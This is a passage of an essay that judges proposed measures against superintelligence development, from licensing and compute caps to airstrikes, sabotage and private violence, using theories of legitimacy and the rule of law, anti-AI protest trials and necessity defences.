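# Democratic legitimacy and the rule of law as tests of acceptable measures against AI

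## Claimed stakes, proposed measures and what legitimacy means

Democratic legitimacy and the rule of law are standards for judging how governments and others use power. The first concerns who has the right to decide, and the second concerns how officials make and apply rules. Both matter to the argument over artificial intelligence because some researchers and campaigners believe that superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone. Several of them want governments to stop its development, by force if necessary. People who accept the danger still have to decide which means of stopping it are acceptable, and their answer also affects people who reject it, who would have to live under the same measures.

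In this debate, a drastic measure is one that overrides important rights, interests or sovereignty to stop AI development. Both a ban on a line of research and an airstrike meet this definition.

### The claimed stakes

In the narrower form of the claim, the loss is the death of everyone now alive, about eight billion people. The wider form also counts every generation that would otherwise have followed.

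Most policy arguments for a ban need only the narrower form. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a model treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. They hold that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already impose strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths. Even at a sceptic's estimate of 1%, the figure is 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

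The wider form owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many lives never begin for each moment that humanity delays settling space. It assumed some 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, and 10 billion biological humans around each. On those assumptions, every second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk still matters far more than haste. Existential risk here means the risk that something wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so whether the future happens at all matters far more than when it starts. By his reckoning, cutting existential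 risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one percent of a future that lasts a billion years is 10 million years.

Bostrom's result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. He also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because it harms people who exist at some time, not because it prevents further lives from beginning. On this view, each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average. He judged this loss very important but not completely dominating, in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that if people alive today might survive to enjoy what advanced technology brings, delay harms them, which bears on any long ban. They then have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

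Bostrom later drew a rule of thumb from the wider form, which he named maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He acknowledged that there are other moral ends. Taken strictly, though, the rule leaves little room for tests of legitimacy, because it favours a measure that lowers the risk even slightly, whoever carries it out, unless the measure raises the risk in some other way.

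*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against the maxipok rule with a worked example. In it, a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would lock in more authoritarian control and so make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth V, the expected value is 0.99V without the world government and 0.95V with it. The gain from safety is 0.01V and the loss from a worse future is 0.05V, yet someone following maxipok would count only the gain and choose the world government. The example matters for proposals to create a global body strong enough to enforce a ban, because astronomical stakes increase the harm a bad body would do as much as they increase the benefit of having one.

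Cremer and Kemp (2021) raise a more political objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the wider form rests on beliefs that few people share: that technology should carry us beyond the human condition, that more happy lives are always better, and that effects on the far future outweigh effects on the present. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They concede that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry that a small group could use stakes of this size to justify exceptional and dangerous action, and they want democratic deliberation to shape policy instead. Most of this criticism does not apply to the narrower form, since nobody needs an unusual moral theory to think that the death of everyone alive would be terrible.

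### How likely the experts think it is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists that figure alongside older ones of 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

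Surveys give lower numbers, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Across different phrasings, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version of the question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which gives those two figures, also reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question. That figure probably reflects who attends such events more than the risk from AI.

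*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from a more recent panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Some of the people who supply these numbers distrust them. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that no scientific method exists for setting the odds, and quotes estimates of doom ranging from 99.99%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat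 of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worries them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. This is weaker evidence against the danger than it looks, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

The spread of opinion matters more than any single estimate when a government chooses its measures. If it acts on an estimate of 10%, it will impose burdens on people who put the chance at 1% or zero, and it cannot prove them wrong beforehand. So it needs a justification that does not depend on everyone accepting its estimate.

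### Seven measures

The proposals, and the acts that people fear might follow from them, range from ordinary regulation to violence. Seven cases cover the ground.

| Measure | Who acts | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with mandatory testing | A national regulator | A company may not train or release a powerful model until the model passes safety tests |
| Chip registry | A regulator or treaty body | Owners report the specialised chips that run and train AI, and inspectors check them |
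| Cap on training compute | States, alone or by treaty | Nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation |
| Research ban | States, alone or by treaty | The law forbids research that brings ASI closer |
| Open airstrike | A state or coalition that admits the act | Aircraft or missiles destroy a data centre in a non-party, a state that has not joined the treaty or has left it |
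| Covert sabotage | A state that hides its part | Agents damage the chips, software or power supply of an AI project |
| Private attack | People with no public authority | Attackers injure staff or destroy property at an AI company |

Some experts want governments to license AI as they do many other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues consider licensing insufficient because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. Their draft agreement combines a chip registry, a research ban and a training cap of 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). It also allows states to disrupt superintelligence projects if other pressure fails. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the cap would allow. A ban need not begin with a treaty. Axios reports that Senator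 Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban in the United States.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the airstrike proposal into public debate in 2023, when he wrote in TIME magazine that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he defends such force as lawful and predictable, and rejects private violence.

The measures in the table differ more sharply in who acts, how openly, and on what authority than in how much harm they do. Legality and legitimacy concern these differences. The table does not rank measures by harm, since a research ban may end thousands of careers, while a saboteur may hurt no one and a missile may hit an empty building.

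### Legality and legitimacy

Legality means conforming to the law in force, domestic or international. Lawyers may argue over a particular case, but statutes, treaties, custom and precedent set the standard.

Legitimacy has a descriptive sense and a normative one, which writers often confuse. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, for an order that the people under it believe has a claim on their obedience, whether because of tradition, the charisma of a leader or the legality of its rules. His definition of the state, as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, relies on this sense. A Weberian can call a dictatorship legitimate without approving of it. Political philosophers more often use the word normatively, for the moral right to make and enforce a decision, whatever the public believes. Tests of acceptable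 measures need the normative sense, because otherwise a government could pass them by using propaganda to convince people that it had this right. Belief still matters in practice, since people are more likely to evade a ban that they think nobody had the right to impose.

Philosophers disagree about where the moral right to decide comes from. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tied authority largely to results. He held that, roughly, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A competent body that prevented extinction might meet that standard even if nobody had voted for it. Defenders of democratic legitimacy think the right to decide comes from a procedure that gives the people who live under a decision an equal say in it, either directly or through elected bodies. When citizens disagree in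 good faith about facts and values, as they plainly do about ASI, an equal say lets them settle the matter without treating anyone's judgement as worth less. The weakness of the procedural view is that majorities can be wrong, and nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

Democratic legitimacy is harder to apply between states, because some of the governments that join treaties never face a free election. The coalition that Scher and colleagues envisage, led by the United States and China, would have this problem.

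### The rule of law

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known list of requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He told the story of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to something that law needs:

1. Rules must be general, and not a string of one-off orders.
2. Officials must publish them.
3. They must apply to future conduct, not past conduct.
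4. People must be able to understand them.
5. They must not contradict one another.
6. They must not demand the impossible.
7. They must stay reasonably constant over time.
8. Officials must act in line with the rules that they have announced.

Fuller thought that complete failure on any one of these leaves no legal system, while partial failure is a matter of degree. The list rules out some ways of regulating AI. A law against "dangerous AI research" that doesn't define the term fails on clarity, and a new penalty for last year's training run is retroactive. Constancy is harder to satisfy because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. A fixed cap on computation therefore grows weaker each year, but developers can't plan around a cap that changes every month.

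Raz, in his 1977 essay "The Rule of Law and its Virtue", started from the idea that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. He kept much of Fuller's list but put more weight on institutions: independent and accessible courts, fair and unbiased hearings, judicial review, and limits on the discretion of police and prosecutors. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the tool work well whatever it is used for. He accepted that an undemocratic system that denies human rights could satisfy the rule of law better than some democracies do.

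Fuller's and Raz's requirements are "thin" accounts of the rule of law. They cover the form of law and the institutions and procedures that apply it. "Thick" accounts add substantive requirements. In *The Rule of Law* (2010), Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, included the protection of fundamental human rights and the state's compliance with international law. A worldwide research ban with published definitions, fair trials and independent courts could satisfy a thin account even if it closed down most of a science, but a thick account also requires the ban to respect freedom of inquiry and expression. Covert sabotage fails on either account, because its target has no published rule to follow and no court to appeal to. The thin account is the better starting point, since supporters and opponents of a ban can apply it without first agreeing on a list of rights.

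### How law and legitimacy come apart

A measure can be both lawful and legitimate. When an elected legislature forbids airlines to fly aircraft that have not passed safety certification, few people would deny that the ban is both.

South Africa's pass laws, which controlled where Black South Africans could live and work under apartheid, were lawful but lacked democratic legitimacy. Parliament enacted them and courts enforced them, but most of the people they bound had no vote in electing that parliament.

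NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is the standard proposed example of an illegal but legitimate use of force. NATO acted to protect Kosovo Albanians without authorisation from the UN Security Council, and an independent international commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. Many lawyers and governments disagree, partly because any state can claim a good cause. A coalition that bombed a data centre without legal authority would have to make a similar argument with weaker evidence, because the atrocities in Kosovo were visible, while an ASI disaster would still be a forecast.

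Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs in a private campaign against modern technology. His campaign was unlawful, and it was illegitimate because nobody had given him the right to decide for everyone else.

### Five tests

Five tests turn these general ideas into questions about a particular measure.

- Who may use force? Under the test of treaty enforcement, only states may, and only under a treaty that they have ratified.
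- How must an enforcer treat the people it restricts or accuses? Due process requires notice, a hearing, evidence, an impartial decision-maker and a chance of review.
- Is the measure worth its cost? Proportionality requires a proper aim, means no harsher than necessary, and a cost no greater than the value of what the measure protects.
- Have the people affected agreed? Consent requires their approval, in person or through representatives who answer to them.
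- What happens if the alarm proves false? Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a measure and its effects.

A measure can pass one test and fail another. Voters may approve a research ban that gives accused scientists no hearing, and a secret operation that disables a few servers may be easier to undo than a treaty that took ten years to negotiate.

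## Lawful force, private violence and civil disobedience

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that anyone who really thought AI companies were about to kill everyone would attack those companies, so the belief must be either insincere or dangerous. Yudkowsky gave the fullest reply in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

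### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article proposed airstrikes as part of a call for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He has since said he was so blunt about enforcement because an unenforced treaty would not stop anyone, and because wars have often begun from one government's failure to see what another would fight over. Many readers took the article as a call for violence, and he answers them in the 2026 essay with a moral argument and a practical one.

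The moral argument has four steps:

1. All law rests on force. Someone who refuses to pay taxes faces a fine, then jail, and then a bullet if they try to escape.
2. In a well-run state, officials want people to foresee that force and avoid it. A person who pays the tax knows that nobody will come for them.
3. The force comes from a short list of sources, such as a country, a state and a city, and ordinary people can learn the rules of each.
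4. Private violence has neither feature. Nobody can learn the rules of every possible attacker, so nobody can be sure of staying safe by obeying them.

Yudkowsky concludes that calling for a law is morally different from calling for attacks, even though a police officer's bullet does the same damage as anyone else's.

The practical argument starts from the danger itself:

1. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other.
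2. A ban therefore works only if it applies everywhere. If Iceland alone allowed the data centres, developers could build the superintelligence there.
3. The people and companies involved are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he leads, Google would find someone else to run it. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed.
4. Partial success does not bring partial safety. Stopping one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research only moves the same catastrophe to a slightly later date.
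5. Private violence can reach only particular people and buildings.

Private violence therefore cannot prevent extinction, no matter how desperate the person who commits it is. Yudkowsky compares such a person to the parent of a child with cancer who starts killing puppies. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

Each argument can stand without the other. If the moral argument fails, and a policeman's force is no better than a bandit's, private attacks would still be pointless cruelty, because they would hurt people without lowering the risk. But the practical argument gives no reason to reject unlawful force that worked worldwide, such as a secret campaign by several powerful states. If the practical argument fails, and violence could delay the danger by several years, the moral argument would still count against it. Yudkowsky does not say how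 heavily, though, and on the estimates that advocates of a ban accept, hundreds of millions of expected deaths would weigh on the other side.

Readers noticed this gap, and according to a comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, some asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. He replied that he had not said so, and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In that essay he argues that people evolved to readily find noble reasons for seizing power, so someone who concludes that a murder would serve the greater good should distrust that conclusion before distrusting the rule against murder. Because this argument is about the reliability of the person judging, it applies whether or not violence would work.

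The fourth step of the practical argument is the most open to doubt. Another commenter points out that delay has value if people use it. The loss of one leading laboratory might give people months to pass laws or make progress on alignment, and local restrictions can add up and spread. The commenter had lawful local measures in mind, and a further reply distinguished these from political violence on the grounds that violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a worldwide ban requires. On this reasoning, a city ordinance differs from a firebomb in its effect on later cooperation, and replaceability has little to do with the difference. The practical argument therefore depends on the claim that violence damages its own cause, for which the evidence is less settled than Yudkowsky suggests.

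### Objections to the moral argument

Many libertarians deny that being predictable makes a threat acceptable. A protection racket has a known collector and a fixed price, and it leaves shopkeepers alone if they pay. Yudkowsky concedes part of this. A lord who takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest every year is predictable but still unjust. Predictability gives the peasant a way to avoid being killed, which is worth having, but it does not show that the lord has any right to the grain.

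The philosopher Michael Huemer takes the point further in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a man who catches vandals, locks them in his basement and then demands that his neighbours pay for the service. The neighbours would be outraged, and Huemer asks why we should judge a state that does much the same any differently. He finds none of the usual answers convincing, including that a majority voted for it. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't justify private attacks. It holds the state to the same standard as the man without excusing the man, so a consistent follower of Huemer would object to both a research ban and a firebombing.

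The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to treat lawful force and private violence differently. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with individuals who each have a right to punish wrongdoers, and argues that a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing their rights by unreliable methods, as long as it compensates them for the disadvantage. The person facing punishment is entitled to a procedure that is likely to find the truth, and someone who decides alone that a researcher deserves to suffer does not provide one.

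Another difficulty is that some states do not keep to their own rules. A Russian commenter on the essay found the distinction between lawful and unlawful force surprisingly unintuitive, and later realised that this came from living in Russia. The commenter writes that the state drafts offences such as fraud and extremism so broadly that everyone has committed one, and officials then choose whom to prosecute. Nobody can avoid such force by obeying the law. It violates several items on Fuller's list, above all the requirements that rules be clear, that they not demand the impossible and that officials follow them. Yudkowsky limits his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", so the objection narrows what he has shown without refuting him. His argument defends force that meets the standards of the rule of law, but a worldwide ban would have to rely on many governments that fall short of them.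 A government that wanted to arrest its critics could use a vague offence of "superintelligence research" to do so.

Yudkowsky does not claim that unlawful force is always wrong. In a 2023 reply to critics, he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who raided a federal armoury in Virginia in 1859 to try to start a slave revolt. The people Brown wanted to free had no vote and no standing in court, and the law treated them as property.

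In a long discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader uses English history to argue against the link between lawful force and the state. The reader agrees that predictable punishment is better than chaotic vigilantism but sees no reason why only states could provide it. When Parliament went to war with Charles I in 1642, the reader argues, its force was legitimate because it upheld norms that the Crown was breaking, not because it was part of the state. The claim that the Crown was breaking norms is fair, since Charles had ruled without Parliament for eleven years and raised money without its consent.

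The example shows that force can be lawless even when a head of state orders it. But Parliament was a public body. Voters had elected the House of Commons, though on a narrow franchise, and Parliament published its grievances, passed ordinances and raised an army under public command. Its respect for norms also did not last. In December 1648 soldiers expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with the king. The remaining members set up a court to try him, although the House of Lords had refused to agree. Charles asked by what authority the court sat, and it had no good answer in existing law. Parliament's cause began with a strong claim to defend the constitution and ended in military rule, yet at every stage it had more public standing than any lone attacker could have.

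The same reader goes further, claiming that people without recourse will act in self-defence, and that nobody should hope the sensible people among them will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This claim depends largely on what it means to be without recourse, a question philosophers worked on long before anyone worried about AI.

### Locke and Kant on private judgement

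In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that where there is no government, anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law, even for wrongs against strangers. He reasoned that the moral law still binds everyone in this "state of nature", that a law is useless if nobody enforces it, and that nobody has more authority to enforce it than anyone else. But he thought private punishment would work badly, because people favour themselves and their friends when they judge, and anger makes them punish too harshly. They therefore hand this right over to a community with settled laws and impartial judges.

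Locke allowed people to use force themselves in two cases. A person may kill an attacker when there is no time to call on the law, because no legal remedy can restore a life. A people may also resist its rulers when it has no judge on earth to appeal to, which Locke called an appeal to heaven. He expected this to be rare, because people tolerate much harm until it has spread to most of them or plainly threatens them all.

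Neither opening fits an attack on an AI company. A researcher at a desk is not assaulting anyone, and there is time to go to a court or a legislature. Opponents of AI can also vote, sue, publish and stand for office. Someone who believes extinction is imminent may answer that the harm does threaten everyone, and Locke's words suit that claim well. But Locke relied on the people at large to recognise the threat, and here a minority would have to recognise it on their behalf.

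Immanuel Kant trusted private judgement even less. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that without a common authority, even good-natured and law-abiding people would be insecure, because each would do what seemed right to them, with no reason to defer to anyone else's opinion. He concluded that everyone has a duty to leave that condition and join others under public law. Once they had done so, he permitted open criticism of the ruler but not rebellion.

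Locke objects to private enforcement because people judge badly, so his objection is weaker against someone who judges well. A calm and well-informed expert on AI risk might claim to be free of the bias that worried him. Kant's objection applies to that expert too, because one person's opinion, however sound, gives that person no authority over others who are equally free. Kant's position, however, seems to forbid resistance even to a murderous regime. Some of his modern defenders, such as the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, reply that such a regime is not a state in Kant's sense, since it uses force without law or freedom, and so nobody owes it obedience. An attacker in a country with working courts and elections cannot use this reply.

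### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack of 10 April 2026 is a real case against which to test these arguments. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing an incendiary device at the CEO's home and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They say he wrote against AI companies and carried a list of AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him.

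At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which sends some defendants to treatment instead of trial, but the defence was not then asking for it. ABC7 San Francisco reported that the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was due on 19 August.

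Campaigners against superintelligence condemned the violence. Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were all begging their followers to stay peaceful, as they had before the attack, but more loudly. He ended his essay by wishing that Altman would survive along with everyone else. One commenter had heard that two campaign groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had already turned the suspect away because of his open interest in violence.

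Some critics blamed the warnings, arguing that talk of extinction was bound to provoke someone to violence. Yudkowsky answered that leaders must ask their supporters to behave but cannot guarantee that all of them will, given how common mental illness is. If the chance of a deranged listener were reason enough to silence a warning, nobody could warn of any grave danger. His reply is sound, but speakers are still responsible for how they describe particular people, and calling a named executive a murderer is different from saying that a technology could kill everyone.

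If the allegations are true, the attack illustrates Yudkowsky's practical argument, because OpenAI would have carried on without Altman. It also supports Locke's worry about private judges. A court can dismiss a disturbed accuser's case, but when the accuser is also the judge and enforcer, nobody else examines the evidence until after the harm is done.

### When the law does not act

One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act, since technology companies have more money for lobbying than almost anyone. Another replied that private force would be hopeless even then, because governments treat AI as a military priority and defeating the US and Chinese armed forces would be far harder than winning votes in a legislature.

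"Refuses to act" can describe several situations, which justify different responses. A legislature may not have reached the question yet. It may have heard the case for a ban and rejected it, in which case it has acted, and the losing side has the same standing as anyone else who loses a vote. Or companies may have bought enough influence that no hearing would be fair. Only the last situation comes close to a loss of recourse, and it is a matter of degree. The United States looks more like the first situation than the last, since a sitting senator's proposal for a ban is under public discussion.

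Between waiting and violence lies civil disobedience. John Rawls gave the standard account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The person who commits it appeals to the majority's own sense of justice, and shows respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls had in mind a nearly just society with a working democracy, where citizens usually have a duty to obey even laws they think unjust. He thought disobedience justified there under three conditions:

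1. The injustice is substantial and clear, such as the denial of the vote or of another basic liberty.
2. The protesters have already appealed to the majority in good faith through normal channels, and the appeals have failed.
3. If other groups with equally good claims did the same, the combined disobedience would not break down respect for the law.

Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent international ban, is a good test of this account. The group lists two blockades of an OpenAI entrance and one of a road outside OpenAI's offices in the autumn of 2024. On 22 February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* records that police told them they could continue on the public pavement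 a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Other protesters have used similar methods. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour sit-in.

The blockaders acted openly, and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of Stop AI's lead organisers, said that she would accept the consequences. It is less clear that they were appealing to the majority. Rawls distinguished an appeal from a threat, and a locked door stops people from going to work whether or not they are persuaded. A few hours of obstruction probably count as an appeal, since nobody could have expected such a short blockade to stop OpenAI, but a blockade that lasted until the company gave in would not.

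Rawls's first condition is harder to meet. He limited it to violations of basic liberty and equal opportunity because citizens can recognise those without settling hard questions of fact. He left out most economic injustice because people disagree too much about whether it has occurred. People disagree at least as much about superintelligence. Stop AI could reply that it is wrong to expose people to a serious chance of death without asking them, whether that chance is 1% or 50%. That is a better argument than one that relies on a particular forecast. But the size of the risk still matters, because societies impose small risks of death on people all the time, such as those from traffic and air pollution.

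The second condition was at best partly met. On Rawls's account, Stop AI should first have tried to persuade elected officials, but it chained the company's door before making much effort to do so. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall because legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, thinks Rawls asks too much of people who disobey the law. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she defends some disobedience that is uncivil, meaning covert, evasive, anonymous, offensive or more destructive than Rawls would allow. People who hid fugitive slaves in the 1850s broke the law in secret and tried not to be caught, and a theory that implies they were wrong to do so must contain a mistake. Delmas argues that the reasons people usually give for obeying the law can also require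 them to break it. One is the Samaritan duty to help someone in grave danger when doing so doesn't involve unreasonable risk or sacrifice. She still requires those who disobey to respect other people's basic interests, including life and bodily safety, and to choose the least harmful course that would serve their purpose.

If an AI company employee secretly gave regulators evidence of a danger that the company was hiding, the leak would fail Rawls's test because the employee acted covertly and tried to escape punishment. Delmas's account could justify the leak, and most people would probably agree with her. The attack on Altman's home would fail both tests. It put lives at risk and rescued nobody, so it could not fulfil a Samaritan duty, which is a duty to rescue.

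### The necessity defence

Someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm may also have a defence in court. The textbook example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, and modern courts find no crime in this. Kant considered a harsher case, in which a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank that can hold only one of them. He thought the act was wrong but that a court could not usefully punish it, because the threat of a later sentence cannot outweigh the fear of drowning now.

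California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove six things, each as more likely than not:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant really believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
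5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Stop AI had planned to use this defence since its 2024 blockades, and Kaufmyn was the first member to go on trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that a judge had quashed her lawyer's subpoena of Altman before the trial began. The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about AI. It convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

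Kaufmyn's lawyer said that the judge later dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, ordered to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's offices, and given fines that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person anywhere to be jailed for an anti-AI protest.

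Juries do not give reasons, but the six elements suggest where the defence was weak. Nobody seems to have doubted that Kaufmyn was sincere, and she had no part in building the technology. If the danger is real, blocking a door is trivial by comparison. The emergency is harder to establish. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes her as seeing "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which is a long time for a court used to emergencies as immediate as a blizzard. She also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the pavement a few feet away.

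The fifth element was probably the hardest to prove. Russell could help to show that a reasonable person may fear superintelligence, but not that a reasonable person would expect a chain on one company's door to prevent it. Yudkowsky's practical argument supports the prosecution here, because if no single company's closure would prevent extinction, then closing one office for part of a day was not necessary to prevent it either. A protester can say that the blockade was meant to move public opinion and so lead to a ban, but the more steps there are between the blockade and preventing extinction, the more the blockade looks like ordinary campaigning, which can be done lawfully.

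Federal judges in the same region have turned this reasoning into a rule. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about a protest at a tax office against American policy in El Salvador, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that necessity is never available as a defence for indirect civil disobedience, in which people break one law to protest against something else. The judges reasoned that a legal alternative always exists because Congress can always change its mind. The ruling does not bind California's state courts. Lawyers for seven people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for about four hours in 2024 argued at trial that their clients had believed the blockade was necessary to save lives in Gaza, according to Particle News' *Seven activists go on trial over Golden Gate Bridge shutdown*. David (2026) reports in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges,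 but felonies fail* that the jury found them guilty of several misdemeanours and the judge declared a mistrial on the felony charges.

### What climate defendants have won and lost

Climate protesters have tested such defences far more often than opponents of AI, with mixed results. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. Their defence was lawful excuse, which lets people damage property to protect other property, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified about the effects of the plant's emissions. In 2018 a Boston judge found 13 people not responsible, by reason of necessity, for obstructing the construction of a gas pipeline. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so no jury considered the defence.

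Appeal courts in Washington State have gone furthest in letting juries decide on protesters' necessity defences. In 2019 one overturned the burglary conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him present a necessity defence. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a pastor who had blocked a railway used by coal and oil trains could present one too. He had offered evidence that years of lawful efforts had achieved nothing, and the court left a jury to decide whether he had any reasonable alternative left. Under this approach a record of failed petitions and lobbying is evidence for the defence, which gives campaigners a practical reason to satisfy Rawls's second condition before they break the law.

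English courts have moved in the opposite direction. Some defendants had argued that the owners of the property they damaged would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the facts of climate change were too remote from the damage to support this defence. An earlier ruling had established that convicting someone of significant criminal damage does not disproportionately restrict the right to protest. Two Just Stop Oil supporters were prosecuted for spraying orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled out both the consent and right-to-protest defences before the trial and suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. They received suspended sentences in September 2026.

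These cases help Stop AI less than they might seem to. Closing a valve keeps some oil in the pipe, and every tonne of carbon kept out of the air does a little good, as Yudkowsky says of the coal plant. A climate defendant can therefore claim to have directly prevented a small part of the harm, but a defendant who blocks an AI company cannot if superintelligence is as dangerous, and its developers as replaceable, as Yudkowsky believes.

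## Ratified treaties and force against states that did not join

Protesters can block one company's entrance for a few hours, but a treaty can commit states to stop every developer inside their borders. A treaty also has a claim to legitimacy that protesters lack, because its member states have agreed to its limits. That claim is weakest against states that refused to join, but supporters of a ban need it most there, because a superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as one built inside. The parties therefore have to decide what they may do to those states.

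### What ratification adds to a signature

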